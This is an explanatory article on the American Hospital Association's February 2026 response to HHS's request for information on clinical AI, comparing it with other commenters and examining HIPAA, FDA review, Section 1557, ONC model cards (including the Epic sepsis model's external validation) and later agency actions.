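# The American Hospital Association's 2026 letter to HHS on rules for clinical AI

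## The federal request for comments and the hospitals' reply

On February 23, 2026, the American Hospital Association (AHA) wrote to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had asked the public how it could speed up the adoption of artificial intelligence in clinical care. The AHA is the trade body of nearly 5,000 US hospitals, health systems and other health care organizations. American hospitals already have software that drafts clinical notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient, marks suspicious areas on scans and fills appointment schedules. Many federal laws on privacy, medical devices, insurance and payment affect these tools. The AHA asked HHS to fit AI into these existing rules instead of writing separate ones, to remove certain rules that hospitals find burdensome, and to make sure that trained clinicians take part in decisions that affect patients' access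 to care.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) consists of a cover letter and a longer appendix. Ashley Thompson, the association's senior vice president for public policy analysis and development, addressed the response to Steven Posnack, the technology official HHS had named as its contact. Thompson grouped the advice under four headings: synchronize AI policy with existing frameworks, remove regulatory barriers, ensure safe and effective use, and align incentives and infrastructure. The last included the condition that HHS should not pay for AI tools at the expense of other medical services.

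### What HHS asked

On December 4, 2025, HHS issued an AI Strategy that dealt mainly with its own operations. On December 19, it announced a request for information (RFI), a public call for comments that an agency makes before proposing anything. HHS described the RFI as extending the strategy to the health care system at large. The notice, RIN 0955-AA13, appeared in the Federal Register (2025), the government's daily journal, on December 23.

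The department named three levers it could use: regulation, reimbursement, and research. It wanted its regulation of AI to be "well understood, predictable, and proportionate to any risks presented." On reimbursement, meaning what insurers and federal programs pay for care, HHS acknowledged that its own coverage decisions are slow and that covering something new rarely lowers net spending. It asked for payment changes that would give insurers a reason to promote high-value AI tools. The research lever includes public investment and partnerships with companies. In its announcement, HHS had also mentioned "deflationary technologies," tools that bring health costs down. The AHA's comments on payment were mostly about what AI costs hospitals, so the two sides started from different ideas of what payment reform was for.

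HHS then asked ten specific questions. It asked what the biggest barriers to innovation and adoption were, and which regulations, payment policies or programs it should change. Two questions concerned software that does not count as a medical device. HHS wanted to know what new legal problems, such as liability, this software raises and how best to evaluate it before and after deployment. Other questions dealt with private certification and testing, tools that had met or missed expectations, the people inside health care organizations who decide on adoption, data exchange between systems, and research priorities. The ninth question was about what patients and caregivers hope for from AI and what worries them.

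HHS's goal was faster adoption of AI in health care, but at least one respondent, the legal advocacy group National Health Law Program (NHeLP), devoted its reply to the dangers. NHeLP wrote that AI in health care carries a high risk of biased and harmful decisions, and that public trust depends on protections such as transparency and accountability.

### What a comment can change

Comments on an RFI are not binding. HHS promised in the notice to consider every comment that arrived on time but warned that it could not respond to them individually. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it issues a binding final rule. To rewrite any regulation the AHA wants changed, HHS would have to begin that process, and insurers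 and software vendors would get a chance to object.

Research on proposed rules is mixed on how much comments influence agencies. Some of the studies that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Others, using computational analysis of large numbers of comments, found weak links at best between what commenters request and what the final rules contain. In a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Love found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. An RFI comes before officials have committed themselves to a text, so commenters may have more room to persuade them, although the agency is also free to take no action.

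Regulators seem to care about the evidence in a comment. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. By that standard the AHA's letter is uneven. Of its 27 notes, 12 cite the AHA's own letters, testimony and analyses. Most of the others cite government sources, a few cite surveys and analyses from outside bodies, and none cites a journal article. Tran and colleagues found self-citation common among every type of commenter in their sample of 40 federal calls for comment on AI. The letter's lack of regulatory detail is a more practical weakness, because HHS had asked for specific changes with citations to the Code of Federal Regulations. The only part of the Code the AHA cited by number was 42 CFR Part 2, on addiction treatment records. Most of its requests describe a general direction and leave HHS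 to draft the changes.

It is hard to tell how many others replied. Sheppard Mullin's *HHS Asks the Public* reports nearly 500 submissions by the deadline. congress.wiki's *Request for Information*, which draws on data from the government portal Regulations.gov, lists 447. The Federal Register's page for the notice lists 7,330 comments "received." One possible explanation is that the smaller numbers count only the comments HHS had posted, while the largest counts everything that came in. The Federal Register page warns that agencies review submissions and that the public may be unable to read them until the agency approves them. Even if HHS did receive 7,330 comments, many may have had little substance. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments on AI and set aside 10,452 of them as too short to hold much substance.

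HHS officials discussed the replies at a public webinar on June 25, 2026. According to the transcript, HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), they had heard three main needs: coordination across the department, help with putting AI tools into practice, and better ways to judge whether a tool is clinically good. The first matches the AHA's opening request fairly closely. The session covered regulation and research but not payment, and the officials announced no new rule. Rick Abramson of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told listeners to expect some ideas for public comment soon. In August the FDA opened another round of comments by publishing a discussion paper on generative AI, which Reuter (2026) covers in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*.

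### The hospitals' interest and the agencies' powers

HHS regulates the AHA's members. It also pays them through Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, and through the federal share of Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. The association therefore has a stake in nearly everything the RFI covered. It also wrote on behalf of what it calls its clinician partners, including more than 270,000 affiliated physicians and 2 million nurses and other caregivers.

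That stake shows in who would bear the burden of each request. The AHA mostly asked HHS to withdraw, loosen or simplify rules that fall on hospitals, while the new duties it requested would fall on insurers, software vendors and device manufacturers. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026), which represents for-profit hospitals, took a similar position on vendors, saying that developers must be accountable when a flaw in the tool itself causes harm. This doesn't make the requests wrong, and hospitals see the failures of insurers' and vendors' software at first hand, but they are a party to the dispute.

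Four parts of HHS hold most of the rules in question:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. Manufacturers of such software generally have to submit evidence of its safety and effectiveness before they sell it.
- The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the federal insurance programs. It sets Medicare's payment rates and writes the rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits in return for a payment from the government.
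- The health technology office (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Its name was ASTP/ONC when the AHA wrote; HHS (2026) restored the older, shorter one on March 31. In October the office cut 14 of its certification criteria and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported.
- The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces health privacy rules, along with the ban on discrimination by health organizations that take federal money.

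### HIPAA and the organizations it binds

Several of the AHA's requests concern the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Rules under this law set national minimum standards for who may use and disclose health information, how organizations must secure it, and whom they must notify after a breach. They apply to protected health information (PHI), which is health information that identifies a person and is held by an organization subject to HIPAA.

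Whether HIPAA applies depends on who has the data. The law binds "covered entities" (health care providers, insurers and the clearinghouses that process billing data) and their "business associates," the contractors that handle PHI on their behalf. A company that drafts visit notes for a hospital is a business associate and must protect the patient information it receives. If a patient types the same information into a consumer chatbot whose maker has no contract with a provider or insurer, HIPAA generally does not apply. The AHA pointed to this gap, writing that certain AI vendors may not meet either definition under current law.

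HIPAA also overrides state laws that contradict it, which is called preemption. Preemption has exceptions, and states have used them to pass many privacy laws of their own.

### The requests

Much of the February letter repeats a response the AHA sent on October 27, 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and had made a similar request for comments on regulatory reform for AI. Whole paragraphs of that response, *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025), reappear almost word for word in the reply to HHS.

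The AHA itself noted that Congress would have to act on preemption and addiction treatment records, and it asked both HHS and Congress to act on insurers' denials. Who can act on the other requests depends on what each agency controls.

| Request | Who could grant it | In the October 2025 letter? |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulation** | | |
| Synchronize AI policy with existing health rules | HHS | Yes |
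| Withdraw the proposed HIPAA cybersecurity rule | HHS | In milder form |
| Strengthen HIPAA's preemption of state privacy law | Congress | Yes |
| Remove the remaining special rules for addiction treatment records (42 CFR Part 2) | Congress, where the statute requires them | Yes |
| Put trained clinicians in the loop when AI affects access to care | HHS for Medicare Advantage; Congress for a wider mandate | Yes |
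| Hold outside vendors with PHI to HIPAA-level standards | Probably Congress, for vendors outside HIPAA's definitions | Yes |
| Set risk-based standards for AI devices after deployment | HHS, through the FDA | Yes, as voluntary standards |
| Keep clarifying which rules apply to clinical and to administrative tools | HHS | No |
| **Payment** | | |
| Do not fund AI payment by cutting other services | Congress, where Medicare law requires offsets | No |
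| Count validation time, maintenance, cybersecurity insurance, software and storage in payment rates | HHS, through CMS | Only by reference to earlier comments |
| **Infrastructure** | | |
| Work with other agencies on digital training and possible grants, especially for rural and underserved areas | HHS with other agencies; Congress for new money | Yes |
| **Research** | | |
| Give health care providers a formal say in research and policy priorities | HHS | No |

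HHS could act on some of these requests quickly. It can drop a proposal it never finalized, or issue non-binding guidance, without the full procedure for a new rule. But the AHA's cover letter cites the patchwork of state privacy laws and 42 CFR Part 2 as two examples of regulatory barriers to AI, and HHS can't change the statutes behind either. It can only urge Congress to act.

The AHA had also changed some of its positions since October. It had told the White House office that HHS should make the requirements in the cybersecurity proposal voluntary, but by February it wanted HHS to drop the whole proposal. It also no longer asked to stop reporting data breaches that affect fewer than 500 people. In October the AHA had called for voluntary standards for AI devices before and after deployment, but in February it suggested that the FDA could add monitoring requirements for manufacturers,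 scaled to the risk of the tool. It had written to the FDA about AI devices on December 1. The AHA also added a call for insurers to explain how an algorithm contributed to a denial.

In its answers to HHS's numbered questions, the AHA also supported a streamlined, voluntary certification for AI vendors, to give hospitals without a team to vet products some baseline assurance. It called unclear liability a significant barrier to adoption and asked HHS to support reasonable standards for what developers disclose. On governance, it cited survey data showing that 74% of hospitals had more than one team evaluating predictive AI, but acknowledged that many rural and safety-net hospitals, which lacked staff for that work, had not deployed AI tools at all. The letter does not separately answer the ninth question, on the concerns of patients and caregivers.

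## The main argument: fit AI into existing health rules

The AHA's first request was that HHS should build its AI policy into the health rules that already exist. The American Hospital Association argued that these rules already deal with many of the things that could go wrong with AI, and it listed six areas:

- Privacy: HIPAA covers AI along with other health information technology.
- Cybersecurity: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, publishes a security framework, and HHS publishes its own performance goals. Both are voluntary.
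- Testing before sale: the FDA's review of medical device software includes AI.
- Transparency: ONC required the makers of certified record software to disclose certain facts about AI.
- Discrimination: OCR's rules forbid organizations that take federal money to use algorithms that discriminate.
- Coverage decisions: under CMS's rules for Medicare Advantage, AI cannot "act alone" to deny or end services, and plans must make sure their tools are accurate and free of bias.

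The AHA reasoned that a standalone set of AI rules could repeat some of these duties and leave people unsure which rules applied when. A company that sells image-reading software, for example, might have to prove to a new AI regulator what it had already proved to the FDA. In the AHA's view, standalone rules would hamper innovation and put "artificial barriers" in the way of new tools. It wanted HHS to clarify and update the existing rules instead, and the agencies to coordinate their policies and guidance.

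The AHA conceded that regulators designed many of the rules on devices, privacy and payment around static technologies, and that there may be gaps in regulation. It did not identify the gaps in this passage, but its other requests suggest several. It wanted HIPAA-level duties for vendors that HIPAA does not cover, more monitoring of AI devices after sale, and guidance on documentation, security and reporting for software that is not a device. The AHA was therefore willing to accept some new duties, especially for other companies, as long as they came through laws and agencies that hospitals already deal with.

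This part of the letter has no citations. The AHA named no bill that would create a standalone regime and gave no example of a hospital that had to meet the same requirement twice. HHS had not proposed a standalone regime in its request for comments either. The argument is plausible, but it needs testing against actual kinds of software.

### Four tools and six frameworks

The table shows which of the AHA's six frameworks cover typical versions of four tools. A sepsis-risk score runs inside a hospital's record system, estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts staff when the chance is high. Image-reading software marks suspected strokes or tumors on scans. A note-writing assistant listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's notes. An insurer's denial algorithm recommends whether to refuse payment for care that a doctor has requested.

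| Framework | Sepsis-risk score | Image-reading software | Note-writing assistant | Insurer's denial algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (HIPAA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity (NIST framework, HHS goals) | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Testing before sale (FDA) | Depends partly on whether clinicians can review its advice independently | Yes | Generally no | No |
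| Transparency (ONC) | Yes when the AHA wrote; ONC cut the requirement in October 2026 | Generally no, if sold separately from the record system | Generally no | No |
| Discrimination (Section 1557) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the insurer takes federal money |
| Coverage decisions (CMS) | No | No | No | Only in Medicare Advantage |

HIPAA is the only binding framework that clearly applies to all four tools. But it governs what organizations do with patient data, and barely addresses whether a tool's output is right. A hospital could comply fully with HIPAA while using a sepsis score that misses half of all cases.

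The AHA's concern about duplication is well founded for rules on bias, where the overlap is easiest to see. An insurer that uses an algorithm in Medicare Advantage must keep it free of bias under CMS's rules and avoid discriminating with it under Section 1557. If Congress passed an AI law with its own bias standard, the insurer might have to satisfy three definitions of bias and complete three sets of paperwork.

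Most of the other duties don't duplicate each other. For image-reading software, the FDA examines the manufacturer's evidence before sale, HIPAA controls how the hospital and its vendor handle the scans, and Section 1557 applies when the hospital uses the software on patients. If HHS dropped one of these duties, the other two would not replace it.

Some of the existing rules also depend on each other, so when an agency removes one, another can become harder to follow. Section 1557 requires a hospital to look for tools that use traits such as race or age. For a sepsis score in certified record software, one place to look was the model card, a set of facts about a predictive tool that the software had to show its users. ONC cut the model card requirement in October 2026, so the hospital still has to search, but the search is harder. ONC had proposed the cut in December 2025, two months before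 the AHA listed this transparency requirement among the existing frameworks.

The fewest rules apply to the note-writing assistant. Suppose it records a drug the patient never mentioned. HIPAA requires the hospital to keep the entry private and secure. The FDA generally does not review software that only drafts notes, and CMS's rules on coverage decisions don't apply. None of the six frameworks clearly requires anyone to measure how often the assistant makes such mistakes. The doctor should catch the error before signing the note, and a harmed patient could sue for malpractice, but the AHA's list includes neither safeguard.

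When an insurer uses an algorithm to deny coverage, CMS's rule protects a retired person in a Medicare Advantage plan but not a worker whose employer buys insurance from the same company. The AHA complained about denials by commercial insurers in general and wanted both HHS and Congress to act, so in this case it was asking for more than the existing framework provides.

### The non-discrimination rule

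The AHA gave the discrimination rule one sentence, although it addresses hospitals' use of algorithms more directly than the other five frameworks do. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. It covers nearly all hospitals because they treat Medicare and Medicaid patients. Congress built Section 1557 on four older civil rights laws, including Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color and national origin.

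In 2024 HHS added a provision on decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210. It covers any "patient care decision support tool," which HHS defined as any tool, automated or not, that an organization uses to support clinical decision-making. That includes machine-learning models as well as a paper formula that adjusts a kidney test for race. HHS excluded tools for purely administrative work such as billing and scheduling. The note-writing assistant is hard to classify because a plain transcript of the visit looks administrative, but a draft that suggests a diagnosis supports a clinical decision.

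The provision has three parts. Organizations must not discriminate through their use of these tools. They must make ongoing, reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that its use leads to discrimination. HHS gave organizations until May 1, 2025, to comply with the second and third parts.

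If a sepsis score uses the patient's age, the hospital has to find this out and address the risk. It might check whether the alerts are equally reliable for older and younger patients, or warn staff about a known weakness. It does not automatically have to abandon the score or remove age from it, because HHS did not ban such inputs outright.

HHS said in 2024 that it would judge whether an organization's effort was reasonable by considering its size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what information the developer had provided, and whether the organization had a process for evaluating its tools. A large teaching hospital would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic.

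These duties fall on the organizations that use the tools, and generally not on the companies that make them. In its one sentence on the rule, the AHA mentioned the ban but not the duties to identify tools and reduce risks, which apply to its own members. It also said the rule covers all health care providers and insurers, but the rule doesn't cover a clinic that takes no federal money. The AHA complained elsewhere in the letter that developers may treat parts of their algorithms as proprietary, which makes it hard for hospitals to find flaws. A hospital can therefore be responsible for bias in a tool without the information it needs to detect it. The AHA could have used this as an example of a gap in the existing rules.

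In late 2026 it is uncertain how much practical force the rule has. OCR still enforces the statute behind it. In September HHS (2026) announced that OCR had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 at Duke's School of Medicine, although that case was about student admissions, not clinical software. But HHS also issued a final rule in 2026 that ended the use of "disparate impact" to determine discrimination under Title VI. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The health policy research organization KFF examined the change in *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

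Algorithms can easily have this effect. A tool that estimates patients' needs from their past medical spending may not use race as an input, but it could still underestimate the needs of groups that have had less access to care. The duty to identify tools would not cover it, since none of its inputs measures a protected trait. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but without the disparate impact standard, OCR would find it harder to show that the tool discriminates by race. Private plaintiffs could not bring disparate impact cases under Title VI in OCR's place, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they may sue only over intentional discrimination.

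Title VI does not cover sex, age or disability, so the change should matter less for those. It is also hard to predict how far OCR will apply it to Section 1557. Even so, the change weakens the AHA's claim that existing rules already take care of bias.

### What other commenters wanted

Other health care organizations that answered HHS also wanted to build on existing law, but they disagreed about whether that law amounts to a framework for AI.

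The Federation of American Hospitals, which represents for-profit hospitals, took the position closest to the AHA's. It wrote that separate privacy rules for AI would risk confusion and burden without protecting patients better. It also warned that AI requirements that conflict with hospitals' existing risk management could weaken it. If HHS did mandate disclosures or let patients opt out of AI, the Federation wanted an exemption for organizations that HIPAA already covers.

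But the Federation also asked for a single federal framework for AI in health care that would override state laws, including those on AI. The AHA had limited its preemption request to privacy law. It is hard to see how HHS or Congress could override state AI laws without writing a rule or law specifically about AI.

The AHA expected a new regime to cause confusion, while the Federation said hospitals are already confused under the present one. It said they struggle to tell when an AI feature inside clinical software counts as a medical device, how retraining a model affects its legal status, and who is accountable when a vendor develops a tool and the hospital configures it. Both groups proposed joint guidance from the FDA, CMS, ONC and OCR. The Federation's account still weakens part of the AHA's argument, because it shows that spreading AI rules across several agencies creates problems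 of its own.

By contrast, AAMC (2026), the association of medical schools and teaching hospitals, wrote that there is no federal regulatory framework and that states have filled the gap with differing standards and penalties. Whether the AHA or AAMC is right depends on what counts as a framework. Plenty of federal law applies to AI in hospitals, as the table shows, but it does not create a general set of duties for people who build or use clinical AI.

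AAMC also raised a problem that the six frameworks leave unsolved. Malpractice law normally requires a patient to show who was at fault, which may be unclear when doctors rely on software whose workings they cannot inspect. AAMC suggested that states could divide the fault among AI developers, record-system companies and health care providers, much as aviation does when automation fails. The AHA thought HHS could help by supporting standards for monitoring and developer transparency, but states set much of malpractice law, so better coordination within HHS would not settle who pays.

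Small providers had a further reason to want clearer federal standards. In January, the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government independently of the administration, held a roundtable with more than seventy participants. They reported that small hospitals often lack the legal and technical staff to check vendors' claims or negotiate contracts. Some worried that a vendor could update a model and change its diagnostic performance without telling the clinician.

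The office recommended national standards for validating and governing AI, with legal protection for health systems whose tools meet them. It wanted voluntary guidance for software outside the FDA's authority, but noted that a timely and well-executed FDA review can spare providers from having to judge a tool's safety themselves. The roundtable was not a representative survey, but this point is a useful corrective to the AHA's emphasis on burden. Without a federal review, a large hospital system can have its own experts assess a tool, while a small hospital may have to go without it or rely on the seller's claims.

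The strongest request for duties specific to AI came from AMIA (2026), a society of more than 6,000 specialists in health data and information systems. It proposed sorting tools by their potential effect on patients:

- Low-risk tools, such as those that organize workflow, would get streamlined oversight.
- Moderate-risk tools would have to demonstrate validation and ongoing monitoring.
- High-risk tools would need thorough evaluation before and after deployment, transparency about the algorithm and continuous monitoring.

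AMIA also wanted guardrails for software that is not a medical device, covering where the training data comes from and how companies make money from patient information. It reasoned that clinicians cannot responsibly rely on a system without knowing how it was assessed, and that they may still be held legally responsible for the results.

HHS could put much of AMIA's plan into existing programs, so the plan is not strictly the standalone regime that the AHA opposed. But it would impose obligations on a tool because it uses AI and poses a certain risk, whether or not it meets the legal definition of a device. The note-writing assistant would then have to meet at least some requirement to show that it works. AMIA did not say which tier the assistant would belong to, and hospitals and vendors would probably argue over that.

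The position of America's Essential Hospitals, which represents hospitals that treat many low-income patients, is less clear. In *Association Comments on HHS AI Request for Information*, Zhu (2026) wrote that the association drew its comments, on how HHS could support hospitals' innovation, from members of its AI Interest Group. Zhu does not mention whether the association preferred separate AI rules.

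NHeLP, which speaks for patients, put protection ahead of faster adoption because of the risk of biased decisions. AMIA reported that patients and caregivers worried that companies might sell their data, that AI might weaken their relationships with clinicians, and that clinicians might use AI without patients' knowledge or consent. AMIA is a professional society and cited no survey for these concerns, so its list is weaker evidence than patients' own testimony would be.

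Still, the AHA's list leaves a gap on consent, because none of the six frameworks gives patients a general right to know that AI played a part in their care, or to refuse it. The Federation of American Hospitals argued against an individual right to opt out. It said hospitals would need a second way of working without AI for every patient who objected, which would be expensive and might cause more errors. Its example was software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations as they order medication. The Federation preferred that hospitals explain how they use AI and obtain one general consent. Its objection is persuasive for a safety check built into the ordering system, but much less so for a note-writing assistant, which a doctor can usually switch off.

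### What HHS did with the comments

At the June webinar, Arman Sharma, from the Secretary's office, explained why HHS was stressing coordination. According to HHS's transcript, Sharma said that in government too often "the right hand doesn't talk to the left hand," and that people wanted consistency and clarity about how and when to approach the department. Sharma added that even under ideal regulation and payment, hospitals and clinics would need help fitting AI into their daily work. Sharma also said that people look to health agencies for a signal of which products are good, and that there was demand for ways to measure what "good" means.

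In its slides, HHS put regulation under the heading "Harmonizing and Coordinating" and promised fewer "regulatory frictions" and more clarity for developers and users. This is close to the AHA's own language, but it doesn't show that the AHA persuaded anyone. HHS had adopted the slogan "OneHHS" before it asked for comments. Healthcare Dive reported that HHS used the slogan for a plan to centralize its own AI tools, with a board of senior leaders from its divisions that would meet at least twice a year. The plan didn't change the rules for hospitals.

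The webinar also gave some idea of how hard coordination will be. The Administration for Community Living, an HHS agency that serves older people and people with disabilities, described a prize contest for AI tools that help caregivers. It judges entrants by its own seven principles, including human accountability and the protection of privacy, dignity and choice. These criteria are sensible for a contest, but meeting them doesn't mean a developer has met the requirements of the FDA or OCR.

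A more difficult case is the ADVOCATE program from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research. The program supports work on an AI agent (software that can carry out a series of tasks itself) for patients with heart failure. The agent would make diagnoses, change medications and order new prescriptions, and the plans include fully autonomous operation. A second AI agent would help supervise it after deployment, and health systems would test the technology in randomized trials.

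ARPA-H wants the FDA to authorize the agent, so the program would use an existing framework, as the AHA prefers. But the AHA had also told HHS that AI tools augment clinicians and that a clinician makes the final decision. Many existing safeguards rest on that assumption. In October the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group, released a governance framework for AI agents. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that industry groups had been working on such guidance in the absence of federal regulation.

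HHS officials promised in June that more would follow "over the coming weeks and months." The main steps since then have come from separate agencies. The FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI in August, ONC cut its certification requirements in October, and CMS issued a roadmap for clinical AI in November. None of these is the joint guidance the hospital groups requested.

The CMS roadmap comes closest to a general policy. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes it as an eight-page document that proposes a "better than today" standard for the safety and effectiveness of AI in clinical settings. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy where the evidence supports it. It would also pursue national standards so that developers do not have to deal with differing state rules. It would not require anyone to adopt AI. The agency acknowledged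 the dangers of false output, bias and security failures. It argued that these dangers need active management, but that people should also compare them with the delays, uneven quality and preventable mistakes in current care.

This is partly what the AHA wanted, since CMS intends to work through existing federal insurance programs. But "better than today" is a new standard written for AI, and its strictness will depend on what CMS chooses as the comparison. A note-writing assistant might fail if compared with the notes of a careful, rested doctor, but pass if compared with notes that a tired one typed at the end of a long shift.

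## What software vendors must tell hospitals about predictive tools

The transparency framework on the AHA's list was ONC's model card requirement, which ends on December 28, 2026. After that, hospitals will generally have to negotiate for information about how vendors built and tested their tools.

### What vendors had to disclose

ONC introduced model cards in its HTI-1 rule, which it released in December 2023. ONC (2024) set February 8, 2024, as the rule's effective date, but vendors had until the end of that year to supply the new information, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Hospitals could therefore expect the cards from January 2025.

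Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's record-sharing programs, so vendors that sell to hospitals have little choice but to certify. *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz, reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

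ONC defined a predictive tool as one that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis score and a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments both fit this definition. An alert that goes off whenever a patient's temperature passes a fixed limit does not fit, because nobody trained it on data. Vendors had to disclose fewer facts about such alerts.

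The duty applied to tools the vendor supplied as part of its certified software, including tools another company had made. If a hospital built its own model or bought one separately, ONC did not require anyone to write a card for it. The certified software only had to let the hospital record the same facts.

For each predictive tool, vendors had to provide 31 "source attributes" in plain language, which users could reach on the screen or through a link. They fall into nine groups:

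| Group | Attributes | What the vendor had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, what its output means and what type of output it is |
| Purpose | 4 | The intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Which patients the training data included, whether inputs included traits such as race or age, how representative the data were, and how relevant they were to the intended setting |
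| Fairness | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the tool had been tested on outside data, who tested it, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the original data and on outside data, and any studies of patients' outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often someone checks accuracy and fairness, and the results on local data |
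| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and how it corrects problems |

*ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from AHIMA, the association of health information managers, explains that organizations were to use these facts to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC did not make that judgment for them or set a minimum accuracy, so a tool with poor results could stay in certified software as long as the vendor disclosed those results.

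Vendors could also state that information was not available for several important fields: external validation, performance on outside data, studies of outcomes, results on local data and the update schedule. A hospital would then know that the vendor had no independent test to show, but it could easily be disappointed if it expected the card to settle whether the tool worked.

HTI-1 imposed a second duty, which ONC called intervention risk management. Vendors had to analyze the risks of each predictive tool they supplied, covering validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They then had to take steps to reduce those risks, set policies for acquiring and using data, and publish a summary of these practices. They also had to review the practices and keep the cards current, because a model's accuracy can decline as patients, treatments or record-keeping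 change, which is known as model drift.

### What a card could show about a sepsis alert

A sepsis model from Epic, the largest vendor of hospital record systems in the US, gave hospitals a well-known reason to want this information. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model although there was little independent evidence on it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

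To measure how well the score ranked patients, the researchers first calculated the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 to its customers, but the researchers found 0.63 at Michigan.

They then looked at what would happen if the hospital alerted staff whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. Scaled to 1,000 hospitalizations, the results come out roughly as follows:

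- 66 patients developed sepsis.
- The model flagged 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis and 159 did not.
- It missed the other 44 patients with sepsis.

The model caught only a third of sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false alarms. Some correct alerts were of little use because doctors had already begun treatment. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time.

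A later study from Michigan suggests that part of the problem was what the score had learned. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that Epic's model did little better than chance once they excluded predictions made after clinicians already suspected sepsis. If a doctor orders a blood test because a patient looks ill, and that order raises the patient's sepsis score, the score may only reflect what the doctor already suspects.

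If a hospital had been able to read a full card before turning the model on, it would have learned from the development section that Epic built the model on data collected from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A hospital with different patients or different antibiotic-ordering habits would have had a reason to be careful. The external validation section would have contained either an outside test or a statement that none was available. After reading the performance section, the hospital could have asked how Epic defined sepsis and whether the reported accuracy included predictions made after treatment began. The maintenance fields would have shown whether anybody was checking the model against recent patients.

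The card would have helped by making it obvious at the time of purchase that the study was missing. Somebody still had to do the study to produce the Michigan result.

These numbers describe an older version of the model and are weak evidence about the alerts hospitals use in 2026. Casey Ross reported for the health news outlet STAT in 2022 that Epic had revised the model after the criticism. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on clinicians' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Local training probably improves accuracy at each hospital, but one hospital's version may then behave differently from another's. That would make a single national test less informative and the fields on local data more important.

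Cards could also help readers detect bias if they knew what to look for. The California Department of Justice (2026) cited a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The study found that the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted costs rather than illness. A card stating that the tool did not use race would have looked reassuring, but the field describing its output would have been more revealing because it would have shown that the tool predicted spending.

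### The AHA's second letter

ONC had proposed ending the requirement as part of HTI-5, a broader deregulatory rule it published on December 29, 2025. The American Hospital Association (2026) listed the requirement among the frameworks to build on, and four days later, on February 27, it wrote to Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, asking the office to keep the requirement.

The AHA said hospitals had told it that the cards were "one of the few examples of transparency standards" that helped them buy and introduce AI tools. It argued that the "black box" nature of algorithms had been a main barrier to adoption, and that hospitals needed to know how developers had designed, tested and evaluated a tool to trust it. This gave ONC a reason to keep the rule even if its only goal was faster adoption. The AHA did not support its argument with a survey or name a hospital that had rejected a tool because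 of its card.

That omission was unfortunate, because ONC's case rested on the lack of such examples. According to California's letter, which quotes the proposal, ONC wrote that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to engage with the information. It said it knew of no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no published research showing that the cards had improved how health care organizations evaluated or used AI.

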